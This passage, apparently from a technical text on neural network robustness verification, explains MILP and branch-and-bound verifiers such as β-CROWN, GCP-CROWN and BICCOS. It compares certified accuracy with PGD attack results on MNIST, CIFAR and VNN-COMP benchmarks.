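If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be 0 or negative, so the neuron is off. If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be 0 or positive, so the neuron is on. A stable neuron doesn't need this variable, because either y = z or y = 0 over the whole perturbation set. The limits on the pixels and the weighted sums between layers are already linear, so the program describes the network exactly.

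Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 brings back the triangle relaxation. The third constraint requires a to be at least y/u, and the fourth is loosest when a is as small as possible. Putting a = y/u into the fourth gives

y ≤ z − l + l · y/u

which rearranges to y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the triangle's upper edge. In the small network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, and both receive 1 at the input (1, 0). With a = 3/4, each may output 1.5, the error that made the triangle fail. With a = 1, each must output 1, and a = 0 is impossible there.

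The program needs a range [l, u] for every neuron, and tight ranges make it much easier to solve. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval bounds, which are quick to compute, and run a linear program only if those bounds don't determine a neuron's sign. On an MNIST network with certified training, their verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per input at radius 0.1, and spent all but 0.08 seconds of that finding the ranges.

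Several earlier MILP verifiers replaced −l and u with a single number M, the larger of the two. For a neuron with a range from −1 to 3, this doubles the triangle's error at z = 0 from 0.75 to 1.5. When Tjeng and colleagues made the same replacement in their verifier, its average time rose to 4,598 seconds and 3% of inputs timed out.

The result also depends on the solver. With the commercial solver Gurobi, the verifier computed this network's error at radius 0.1 as exactly 4.38%. With the free solver GLPK, it could only place the error between 3.50% and 7.30%. PGD and an earlier relaxation had already placed it between 4.11% and 5.82%, so an exact method with a slow solver can give looser bounds than two inexact methods.

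### Branch-and-bound

MILP solvers work by branch-and-bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that several other exact verifiers are versions of the same search. One simple form of it is:

1. Take an open case. At first the only case is the whole perturbation set.
2. Use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin in that case. If the bound is positive, close the case.
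3. Otherwise, run the real network on the image where the relaxation found its lowest margin. If the network misclassifies it, the search ends with an adversarial example.
4. If not, choose an unstable neuron and split the case in two, with the neuron off in one half and on in the other.
5. Repeat until no case is open, which proves that the input is robust.

The search must end, because the relaxation becomes exact once every unstable neuron has a fixed state.

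On the small network with c = 2.5, a verifier must show that the sum of the two ReLUs stays below 2.5. Using the triangle relaxation, it searches as follows.

| Case | Bound on the sum | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | −0.5 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | 0.5 | close |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | −0.5 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | 0.5 | close |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | 0.5 | close |

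When z1 is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 2. When z1 is at least 0, the first neuron outputs exactly z1, but the second is still bounded by its triangle relaxation. At the input (1, 1), z1 is 2 and z2 is 0, and the relaxation allows the second neuron an output of 1 instead of 0, so the bound stays at 3. Splitting on z2 removes this error. The sum is then z1 when z2 is at most 0 and z1 + z2 = 2·x1 when z2 is at least 0, and neither exceeds 2. These three cases cover the whole square, so they prove that the sum never exceeds 2.

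The network has four combinations of on and off states, but the proof needed only three cases because one case covered two combinations. On a large network, a single closed case can cover an enormous number of combinations.

With c = 1.5, the same search finds an adversarial example before it splits anything. The triangle relaxation has its lowest margin where x1 = 1, and the network's actual margin there is −0.5 for every permitted x2. PGD never finds such a point if it starts in the left triangle of the square, because the gradient there is zero, whereas the linear program doesn't depend on a starting point in this way.

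Verifiers differ in how they bound a case and how they choose the next split. Planet, an exact verifier from 2017, uses the triangle. Reluplex, from the same year, keeps the triangle's two lower edges but limits the output only by y ≤ u. On the small network, this raises two bounds from 3 to 4 and leaves the three closed cases unchanged. In general, though, a looser bound closes fewer cases early and leads to more splits. Reluplex splits a neuron after repeatedly failing to make its input and output consistent. Bunel and colleagues use Wong and Kolter's fast backward pass to estimate how much each possible split would raise the lower bound, then split the neuron with the highest estimate.

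A verifier can also split the range of a pixel. Halving the small network's square at x1 = 0 closes the left half, where the triangles bound the sum by 4/3, but the bound in the right half is 8/3. Halving the right half at x2 = 0 lowers the bound in each quarter to exactly 2.5, just short of a proof. Halving each quarter again along x1 completes the proof, with five closed cases instead of three. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting inputs works well for small problems with few inputs but poorly for image networks, where splitting one pixel among hundreds has little effect on the bound.

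### Unstable neurons and solving time

An input with k unstable neurons may need up to 2^k cases. Each unstable neuron also adds a triangle that loosens the first bound, so the verifier must do more splitting to tighten it. Stable neurons add little computation. This fits the earlier comparison of two MNIST networks with the same architecture. The adversarially trained network had more than four times as many unstable neurons as the one with certified training, and verifying it took almost 40 times as long on average.

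The distribution behind those averages is very uneven. On the network with certified training, Tjeng and colleagues report that more than 95% of inputs needed no splitting. On the adversarially trained network, the median input also needed none, but 5% of inputs needed more than about 3,500 search steps and the hardest took 50,360. An exact verifier therefore settles most inputs quickly and spends most of its time on a small number for which the search may never finish.

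A network's total number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A convolutional MNIST network with 48,064 neurons, 312 of them unstable, took 46 seconds per input. A network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. Before the search began, the verifier also ruled out about seven rival classes on the large network, because their highest possible scores were below another class's lowest, but it ruled out none on the small one.

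Weights near zero also slow verification. On the 500-neuron network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of output weights to zero. Clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of inputs that timed out fell from 16% to 3%. The bounds on the error narrowed from between 14.36% and 30.81% to between 15.03% and 18.26%. These narrower bounds apply only to the modified network, so they don't show whether the inputs that timed out on the original network are robust there.

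### Training for stability

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, turned these observations into a training method. They added a penalty to adversarial training for each neuron that might be unstable:

−tanh(1 + l · u)

The product l · u is positive if both ends of the range have the same sign and negative if the range crosses zero. The penalty is close to −1 for a safely stable neuron and close to +1 for one whose range extends far on both sides of zero. For the small network's neurons, l · u = −4 and the penalty is 0.995. Minimising the penalty pushes each range to one side of zero. The ranges come from interval bounds, which are quick enough to recompute throughout training. These bounds are never too narrow, so the penalty acts on every unstable neuron and on some stable ones.

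They combined this penalty with simpler measures and verified each network with MILP. Each table row adds one measure to those above it. All five networks are for MNIST at radius 0.1.

| Training | Unstable neurons | Solve time per input | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 95.04% | 19.00% |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 505 | 22 s | 95.25% | 82.17% |
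| Removal of tiny weights | 503 | 12 s | 95.38% | 89.13% |
| Removal of neurons that rarely switch | 278 | 6.4 s | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| Stability penalty | 101 | 0.5 s | 95.13% | 94.33% |

The verifier had an hour per input in the first row and two minutes in the others, and the first row covers only 100 images. Certified accuracy rose by 75 points while accuracy under PGD barely changed, so most of the first network's undecided inputs were probably robust, but the verifier ran out of time before proving it. This is an inference, because retraining could also have changed the network's true robust accuracy.

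On MNIST, the stability penalty lowered clean accuracy by 0.26 points at this radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowered clean accuracy much more, from 50.69% to 40.45%. Accuracy under PGD also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, but certified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%. The network trained with the penalty is easier to verify, but it may well be less robust than the one trained without it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than an MNIST one.

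### How the gap divides where exact verification finished

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to find the exact robust accuracy of MNIST classifiers at a given l-infinity radius. For the five combinations of network and radius below, their verifier determined whether each of the 10,000 test images could be misclassified within that radius. The first network has two hidden layers of 200 neurons. The others share one small convolutional architecture, and each had certified training for the radius at which it was tested. The figures are error rates, so PGD gives the lower bound and the earlier certified error gives the upper bound. That certified error comes from relaxations, mostly Wong and Kolter's.

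| Training and radius | PGD error | Exact error | Earlier certified error | Missed vulnerability as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 11% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 16% |
| Certified, 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 14% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 25% |
| Certified, 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 42% |

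The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is exact error minus PGD error, divided by certified error minus PGD error. In the first row, this is 0.71 points out of 6.38. The rest of the 6.38-point gap is there because the verifier's bound is loose.

In every row, the looseness of the certified bound accounted for more of the gap than the adversarial examples PGD missed, but the number of images with missed examples grew quickly with the radius. On the convolutional network, PGD missed adversarial examples for 0.27% of images at radius 0.1 and 9.76% at radius 0.4. Each network was trained separately, so the radius may not explain the whole increase, but a larger perturbation set plausibly gives a local search more places to fail.

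On CIFAR-10, the verifier timed out on a few inputs, so the shares are given as ranges. For a network with certified training at 2/255, inputs where PGD missed an adversarial example made up 30% to 37% of the gap. For a much larger network, also with certified training, at 8/255, they made up 39% to 54% of a gap of only two percentage points.

A tighter verifier changes the division completely. Salman and colleagues ran MILP on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and certified training, and MILP finished on every image within their one-hour limit. They also computed certified errors with the optimal linear program, which is the tightest single-neuron relaxation, and with the faster greedy method. The shares are again calculated from the published figures.

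| Radius | PGD error | Exact error | Optimal linear program | Missed share of that gap | Greedy method | Missed share of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 28% | 18.32% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 68% | 41.67% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 89% | 66.85% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 75% | 87.89% | 22% |

At radius 0.3, adversarial examples that the attack missed account for 27% of the gap with the greedy method and 89% with the optimal linear program. The network and attack are the same in both cases, and so is the amount missed, 2.56 points. The share rises because the linear program removes nearly all the looseness. A figure for the share of the gap due to the verifier therefore means little unless it specifies the verifier, attack, network and radius.

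These networks are not very accurate. The one for radius 0.4 misclassifies 68% of clean images, and its gap is less than two points with the optimal linear program and about six with the greedy method. They are also an unusual sample, because MILP tends to finish on networks with few unstable neurons, where relaxations are tightest. Exact divisions of the gap therefore probably understate the looseness on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On those Salman and colleagues tested, proven looseness alone accounted for most of the gap, even though MILP ran out of time on many images.

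The attack in these comparisons was also PGD as it was run at the time. When Tjeng and colleagues examined its misses, they ran it from a single random start, which fails a quarter of the time even on the small network with c = 1.5. More restarts, or AutoAttack's mixture of attacks, would have found some of the adversarial examples it missed and moved the PGD column closer to the exact one.

Attacks can also miss many vulnerable inputs in adversarially trained networks. The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained for stability show this, because MILP left very few of their inputs unresolved.

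| Data and radius | Accuracy under 40-step PGD | True robust accuracy lies between | Missed vulnerability, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.33% and 94.38% | 0.75 points |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.14% | 89.79% and 89.98% | 3.16 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.05% | 80.68% and 81.70% | 10.35 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.92% | 45.93% and 47.79% | 2.13 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.78% | 20.27% and 22.74% | 4.04 points |

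On MNIST at radius 0.3, PGD with 40 steps overstated the robust accuracy of the network trained with the stability penalty by more than ten points. It was also at least 7.81 points too high on the corresponding network without the penalty, so the penalty explains at most part of the gap. Stronger attacks also lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at this radius. Accuracy under a few dozen steps of PGD is therefore weak evidence of true robust accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3, even for a network with a good training method.

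### Binarized networks

Binarized networks also make it possible to settle every input. Their weights and hidden-neuron outputs take only a few discrete values, so verification becomes a problem in propositional logic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, built a logic solver for such networks and trained networks to suit it. The average solving time was at most about a hundredth of a second per image, and no input timed out. The figures below are accuracies for the larger of their two architectures.

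| Data and radius | Under PGD | Exact | Missed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.47% | 91.68% | 3.79 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.90% | 77.59% | 10.31 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 38.22% | 30.49% | 7.73 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.41% | 22.55% | 3.86 points |

Each hidden neuron in these networks outputs 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its input, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore has to use the gradient of a smooth substitute, as in the attacks on thermometer encoding. Jia and Rinard compared several substitutes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each time using the same one in training and in the attack.

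| Substitute gradient | Under PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cut off at −1 and 1 | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| tanh curve | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| tanh curve with steepness chosen to strengthen the attack | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| The same, plus adversarial examples from the verifier in training | 26.41% | 22.55% |

With the first substitute, PGD made the network look twice as robust as it was. PGD also ranked the second network slightly above the third, although the third was more than five points more robust, so the attack's error hid a real improvement in training. Binarized networks are an extreme case, and the sizes of these errors don't carry over to ReLU networks, which have usable gradients over most of the perturbation set. The comparison still shows that how much vulnerability an attack misses depends on the gradients it receives.

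### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

An exact verifier can also measure how far each image is from its nearest adversarial example. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this by binary search in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They started from an adversarial example that an attack had found, used Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed, and narrowed the range until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

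Reluplex was slow, so the network had only three layers of 24 neurons. Carlini and colleagues took ten MNIST images and used Reluplex to search for the nearest adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes, for 90 searches in all. They compared the results with those of an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner, one of the strongest at the time. In the searches that finished, the attack's l-infinity distances were on average about 12% larger than the true minimum, both for a normally trained network and for an adversarially trained one.

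In many individual cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst errors to gradients that initially led away from the nearest example and towards an inferior local minimum. Taking a small step towards the true optimum before starting the attack corrected this, but random steps did not help much. When the attack did badly for one wrong class on an image, it often did badly for others on the same image, so trying every class is less of a safeguard than it seems.

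Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, repeated the measurement on a larger scale, with about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine small networks per dataset. They compared the distance to the closest adversarial example that any of seven attacks found, in any wrong class, with the exact minimum distance from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. The attacks' distances were on average 4.09% too large for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. Faster settings for the same attacks gave almost the same results, at 4.65% and 2.04%.

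The errors are smaller than the earlier 12% partly because Marro and Lombardi pooled several attacks and accepted any wrong class. They also left out the images for which the verifier did not reach the optimum, which were 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. Attacks may do worse on those, since an image that is hard for a verifier may also be hard for an attack.

Relaxations are much less accurate on normally trained networks. For small MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified l-infinity distance was less than half the true one. Measured by distance, most of the gap between attacks and relaxations comes from the looseness of the relaxations. This can change when the measure is accuracy at a fixed radius, because an error of a few percent in distance matters only for images whose nearest adversarial example lies just inside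 the radius. PGD's misses tend to be among these images.

Exact distances also make it possible to tell whether adversarial training moves adversarial examples further away or only makes them harder to find, which attacks alone cannot do. Carlini and colleagues compared their two networks on the 35 searches that finished for both. Adversarial training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was real.

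In 7 of the 35 searches, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. The 35 are also a selected group, because Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 searches on the normally trained network, compared with 81 on the adversarially trained one. For the searches that finished, though, the measured increase in distance to the nearest adversarial example holds against any future attack on these two networks.

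## Adversarially trained networks under successively stronger verifiers

Exact solvers often run out of time on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Since 2020, several research groups have tested new verifiers on the same set of these networks, with the same radii and attacked accuracies. Any additional image that a new verifier certifies was therefore already robust, but earlier verifiers were too loose or too slow to prove it.

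### Seven networks and 200 images

Dathathri and colleagues introduced the networks in 2020 along with their memory-saving semidefinite verifier. One is for MNIST and six are for CIFAR-10, and most are adversarially trained. In names such as CNN-A-Adv, the letter A or B identifies the architecture (B is larger), and "Adv" stands for adversarial training. The l-infinity radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, tested 200 images per network, so each image changes the accuracy by half a percentage point. They used accuracy under PGD as the upper bound on robust accuracy.

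The semidefinite verifier took more than 20 hours per image on MNIST and more than 25 on CIFAR-10. It certified 43.4% of images on the MNIST network, where attacked accuracy is 76.5%, and 32.8% on CNN-B-Adv, where attacked accuracy is 65.0%. (Neither certified percentage gives a whole number of images out of 200, so both must come from a different sample.) PRIMA, which constrains groups of neurons jointly, certified 44.5% and 38.0% in an average of two to six minutes per image, which left gaps of 32 and 27 points between certified and attacked accuracy.

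### β-CROWN and MN-BaB

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, runs branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It bounds each case by working backwards through the network as CROWN does, and it can process many cases at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues put the speed advantage of such methods over a general-purpose solver at two to three orders of magnitude.

CROWN minimises its linear bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set, including images that don't belong to the case. β-CROWN brings the split into the bound with a multiplier, β. Suppose the case is x1 + x2 ≤ 0, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the linear bound is

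margin ≥ 1 − x1 − x2

The right-hand side has a minimum of −1 over the whole square, at (1, 1), but that point lies outside the case. Inside the case, x1 + x2 is never positive, so for any β ≥ 0, adding β · (x1 + x2) can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound stays valid. With β = 1 the terms cancel and the bound becomes 1, which verifies the case. On a real network, β-CROWN uses one multiplier for each split and optimizes them all by gradient ascent.

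On the MNIST network, β-CROWN certified 70.5% of images in an average of 21 seconds. That is 26 points more than PRIMA certified, so at least 26 points of the original 32-point gap between attacked and certified accuracy were due to the verifier's looseness.

MN-BaB, which Ferrari and colleagues published in 2022, adds PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints to branch-and-bound, which tightens the bound for each case but takes longer to compute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could run it on only four of the seven networks. Even with 600 seconds per image, it certified fewer images than β-CROWN on three of them and the same number on the fourth, so the tighter bounds didn't make up for the slower search. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, MN-BaB certified 42.5% in an average of 68 seconds, compared with 44.0% in 6 seconds for β-CROWN.

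### Cutting planes from a MILP solver

Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed that a general MILP solver sometimes settled images on which β-CROWN timed out, and did so with far fewer cases. They traced this to the solver's cutting planes. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. In the small two-input network from earlier, the cut y1 + y2 ≤ 2 removes the false point where the triangle relaxation lets the sum reach 3.

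PRIMA's constraints are also cuts, but each involves only a few neurons in one layer. A MILP solver's cuts can link neurons in any layers and can include the variable a, which is 0 when a neuron is off and 1 when it is on. GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN's bounds to handle any such linear constraint by giving each one its own multiplier.

The cuts come from the commercial solver CPLEX, with its own branching switched off. CPLEX runs on CPUs while branch-and-bound runs on the GPU, and the verifier collects new cuts as they appear. The verifier works on the easiest cases first, so the hard ones can use cuts that arrive later. On a 2020 competition benchmark of 300 CIFAR-10 problems, GCP-CROWN settled all of them in an average of less than five seconds each, while β-CROWN left five undecided after an hour each.

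The gains on the seven networks were smaller. GCP-CROWN raised certified accuracy from 46.5% to 48.5% on CNN-B-Adv and from 70.5% to 72.0% on the MNIST network. The method depends on the MILP solver producing useful cuts before time runs out, which is harder for larger networks.

### Cuts from cases that are already closed

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search itself. Their method, BICCOS, turns each closed case into a constraint on all the others, whereas an ordinary search makes no further use of a case after closing it.

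In their example, the verifier closes the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any adversarial example must therefore have at least one of the two on:

a1 + a3 ≥ 1

(In the paper, the on–off variable is z, so the constraint is z1 + z3 ≥ 1.) The relaxation lets these variables take fractional values, and the new constraint rules out combinations such as a1 = 0.5 and a3 = 0.25. Unlike an ordinary cut, it also removes some real images, those with both neurons off, which is safe because the verifier has already certified them.

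For any closed case, the constraint is

(sum of a over neurons fixed on) − (sum of a over neurons fixed off) ≤ (number fixed on) − 1

In this form, the cut doesn't help the rest of the search that produced it. If the first split was on neuron 1, every case on the other side of that split has a1 = 1, which satisfies a1 + a3 ≥ 1 whether neuron 3 is on or off. BICCOS therefore drops the splits that raised the bound least and checks whether the case can still be verified with those that remain. If switching neuron 3 off is enough by itself, the cut becomes a3 ≥ 1, which forces neuron 3 on in every remaining case, including those that never split on it.

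The small network with c = 2.5 shows how much splitting this can avoid. The earlier search first closed the case z1 ≤ 0, which gives a1 ≥ 1. It then closed the case z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, which gives a1 − a2 ≤ 0. But z2 ≤ 0 alone keeps the sum of the two ReLUs at or below 2, so the second cut can be strengthened to a2 ≥ 1. Together, the cuts require both neurons to be on. Their sum is then 2·x1, which never exceeds 2, so a new search would finish without splitting.

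BICCOS can also explore several shallow search trees before the main search, because a cut found in one tree is valid in all the others. On the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A-Adv, default BICCOS needed an average of 9,903 cases for the harder images it certified, compared with 28,559 for GCP-CROWN and 63,810 for β-CROWN. These averages cover slightly different sets of images, since each verifier certified a different number.

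Zhou, Brix and colleagues ran the last three verifiers below on one machine, with a limit of 200 seconds per image. The PRIMA results come from earlier work.

| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 44.5% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 41.5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
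| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 37.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 38.0% | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 53.5% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

### Clipping the perturbation set

Branch-and-bound verifiers usually compute the range of each hidden neuron once, before the first split, because recomputing every range for thousands of cases would take too long. But each split restricts the case to part of the perturbation set, where many neurons have narrower ranges than those first computed. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) presents a quick way to narrow the computed ranges.

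Their worked example has two inputs, with x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1. The two hidden neurons receive

z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6 and z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7

and the output, which must never be negative, is ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). Over the whole box, z2 ranges from −13 to 5, so the second neuron is unstable.

If the first neuron is off, then x1 − 7·x2 + 6 ≤ 0. Since x1 is at least −1, x2 must be at least 5/7, and since x2 is at most 1, x1 can be at most 1. The verifier can shrink the box to these limits with a simple formula, which the paper calls relaxed clipping. In the smaller box, z2 never exceeds about −2.7, so the second neuron is off too. With both neurons off, the output is exactly 0, which completes this case.

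Complete clipping gives tighter ranges but takes more computation. It finds the largest and smallest values of a chosen neuron's input under the constraint itself, without replacing the allowed region with a box. Here it gives the exact upper limit for z2, which is −3. When a case has several constraints, the method handles them one at a time, so the range may not be the tightest possible. On large networks, the verifier applies complete clipping only to the neurons that seem most likely to improve the final bound.

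On CNN-B-Adv, clipping reduced the average number of cases for BICCOS from 5,758 to 2,678 and the average time from 10.8 to 7.7 seconds, but certified accuracy rose only from 51.0% to 51.5%, a difference of one image. The number of cases can double with each split, so halving the work may let the search go only about one split deeper in the same time.

### Why the same verifier gets different scores

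BICCOS scores 51.0% in this comparison, 3.5 points below the 54.5% in the earlier table, although the network, the attacked accuracy and the 200-second limit are the same. The table below shows the scores on CNN-B-Adv from the three papers.

| Verifier | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Zhou, Brix and colleagues | Zhou, Chavez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 46.5% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| GCP-CROWN | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
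| BICCOS | – | 54.5% | 51.0% |
| Best with clipping | – | – | 51.5% |

Zhou, Brix and colleagues used an H100, a data-centre graphics processor with 96 GB of memory. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues used an RTX 5090 with 32 GB and a different central processor. A time limit doesn't fix how much a verifier can search, which also depends on how many cases it can process at once and how quickly the MILP solver produces cuts. Hardware may not be the whole explanation, since the software may also have changed, and GCP-CROWN certified one more image on the RTX 5090 machine.

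Whatever the cause, BICCOS certified seven fewer images in the later run than in the earlier one, which is more than the three-image gap between BICCOS and GCP-CROWN in the later run. Differences of a few images between papers therefore don't show which method is better. Comparisons on the same machine are more informative, and BICCOS certified more images than GCP-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv in both of them.

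The lower score in the rerun doesn't reduce the lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a later timeout doesn't undo a sound verifier's proof that an image is robust. The best lower bound for CNN-B-Adv on these images is still 54.5%, and it could be higher if some images certified in other runs are not among those 109.

### How much of the original gap was looseness

For the same reason, the lower bound for each network can be the best score from any of these runs. On the MNIST network, the default version of BICCOS certified 75.5% of the images, but a version without the MILP solver's cuts certified 76.5%, which is every image that PGD had failed to break. The lower and upper bounds are equal, so the true robust accuracy on these 200 images is 76.5%.

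The table below starts from the gap that PRIMA left and gives all figures in percentage points.

| Network | Gap with PRIMA | Certified since then | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 15.5 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
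| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 27.0 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The middle column shows how much of the original gap is proven to come from loose verification. This is all of the gap on the MNIST network and 71% to 89% of it on the four small CIFAR-10 networks. Three of those four have only two undecided images each, so PGD overstates their robust accuracy by at most one percentage point on this sample.

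The MNIST result differs sharply from the earlier one for the network that Xiao and colleagues trained for stability. On that network, at the same radius of 0.3, PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 10.35% of all test images. At that rate, about 17 of the 153 images that survived the attack on CNN-A-Adv would have been vulnerable, but none were. So the number of vulnerable images that PGD misses depends on the network and how thoroughly the attack is run, as well as on the dataset and radius.

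On CNN-B-Adv, at least 61% of the original gap came from verifier looseness, but 21 of the 200 images are still undecided, so true robust accuracy on this sample is between 54.5% and 65.0%. The network's size is probably part of the reason so many images remain undecided, since each case takes longer to bound and there are more neurons to split. It can't be the only reason, because CNN-B-Adv-4 has the same architecture and only three undecided images.

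These bounds hold only for the 200 images, not the whole test set. An attacked accuracy of 65% on a random sample of that size has a standard error of about 3.4 points. On every small network except CNN-A-Mix, the remaining gap between the bounds is at most one point, much less than the uncertainty about the network's accuracy on other images.

Choosing splits better has so far done little to narrow the remaining gap. The usual rule in this family of verifiers tries a split on each of several promising neurons and keeps the best. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look two splits ahead instead of one for the first five rounds of the search. On CNN-B-Adv, the verifier settled 93 images with either rule, even with a limit of 450 seconds. The number settled was also unchanged on CNN-A-Mix and on the MNIST network. Among images that needed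 branch-and-bound, lookahead made proofs on these three networks 15% to 22% faster on average. The paper's largest gain, 57% more solved problems, was with a different verifier, Marabou, on a different benchmark.

### Larger networks in the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has included larger image classifiers. Its 2024 benchmarks include three residual networks, which have connections that skip some layers. Two are for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, and one is for TinyImageNet, which has 200. Each dataset has 200 problems, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem.

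Zhou, Chavez and colleagues ran several verifiers on these benchmarks and on two older CIFAR-10 ones. The table shows how many problems each verifier proved, and the last column shows how many problems attacks had failed to break.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
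| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

On CIFAR-100, 37 of the 168 problems (22%) remain undecided, as do 13 of the 157 (8%) on TinyImageNet. Clipping helped more here than on CNN-B-Adv, adding ten proofs to BICCOS's total on CIFAR-100 and six on TinyImageNet. Other verifiers do much worse on the same benchmarks. In the 2024 competition, PyRAT proved 68 problems on CIFAR-100 and 49 on TinyImageNet, although on different hardware.

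Dividing 131 by 200 does not give the certified accuracy of the CIFAR-100 networks, because the problems are not a random sample of images. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the benchmark's designers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify and kept a small share of problems with known adversarial examples, about 18% on CIFAR-100, to help catch verifiers that give incorrect answers. The remaining images are harder to certify than average, but the training used CROWN's bounds, which makes certification easier.

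The 2025 competition used both benchmarks again. α,β-CROWN, which combines β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and clipping, placed first among the seven ranked tools. Each benchmark score is relative to the best tool's score, so a tool gets full marks if no other tool earned more points, even if it left some problems undecided.

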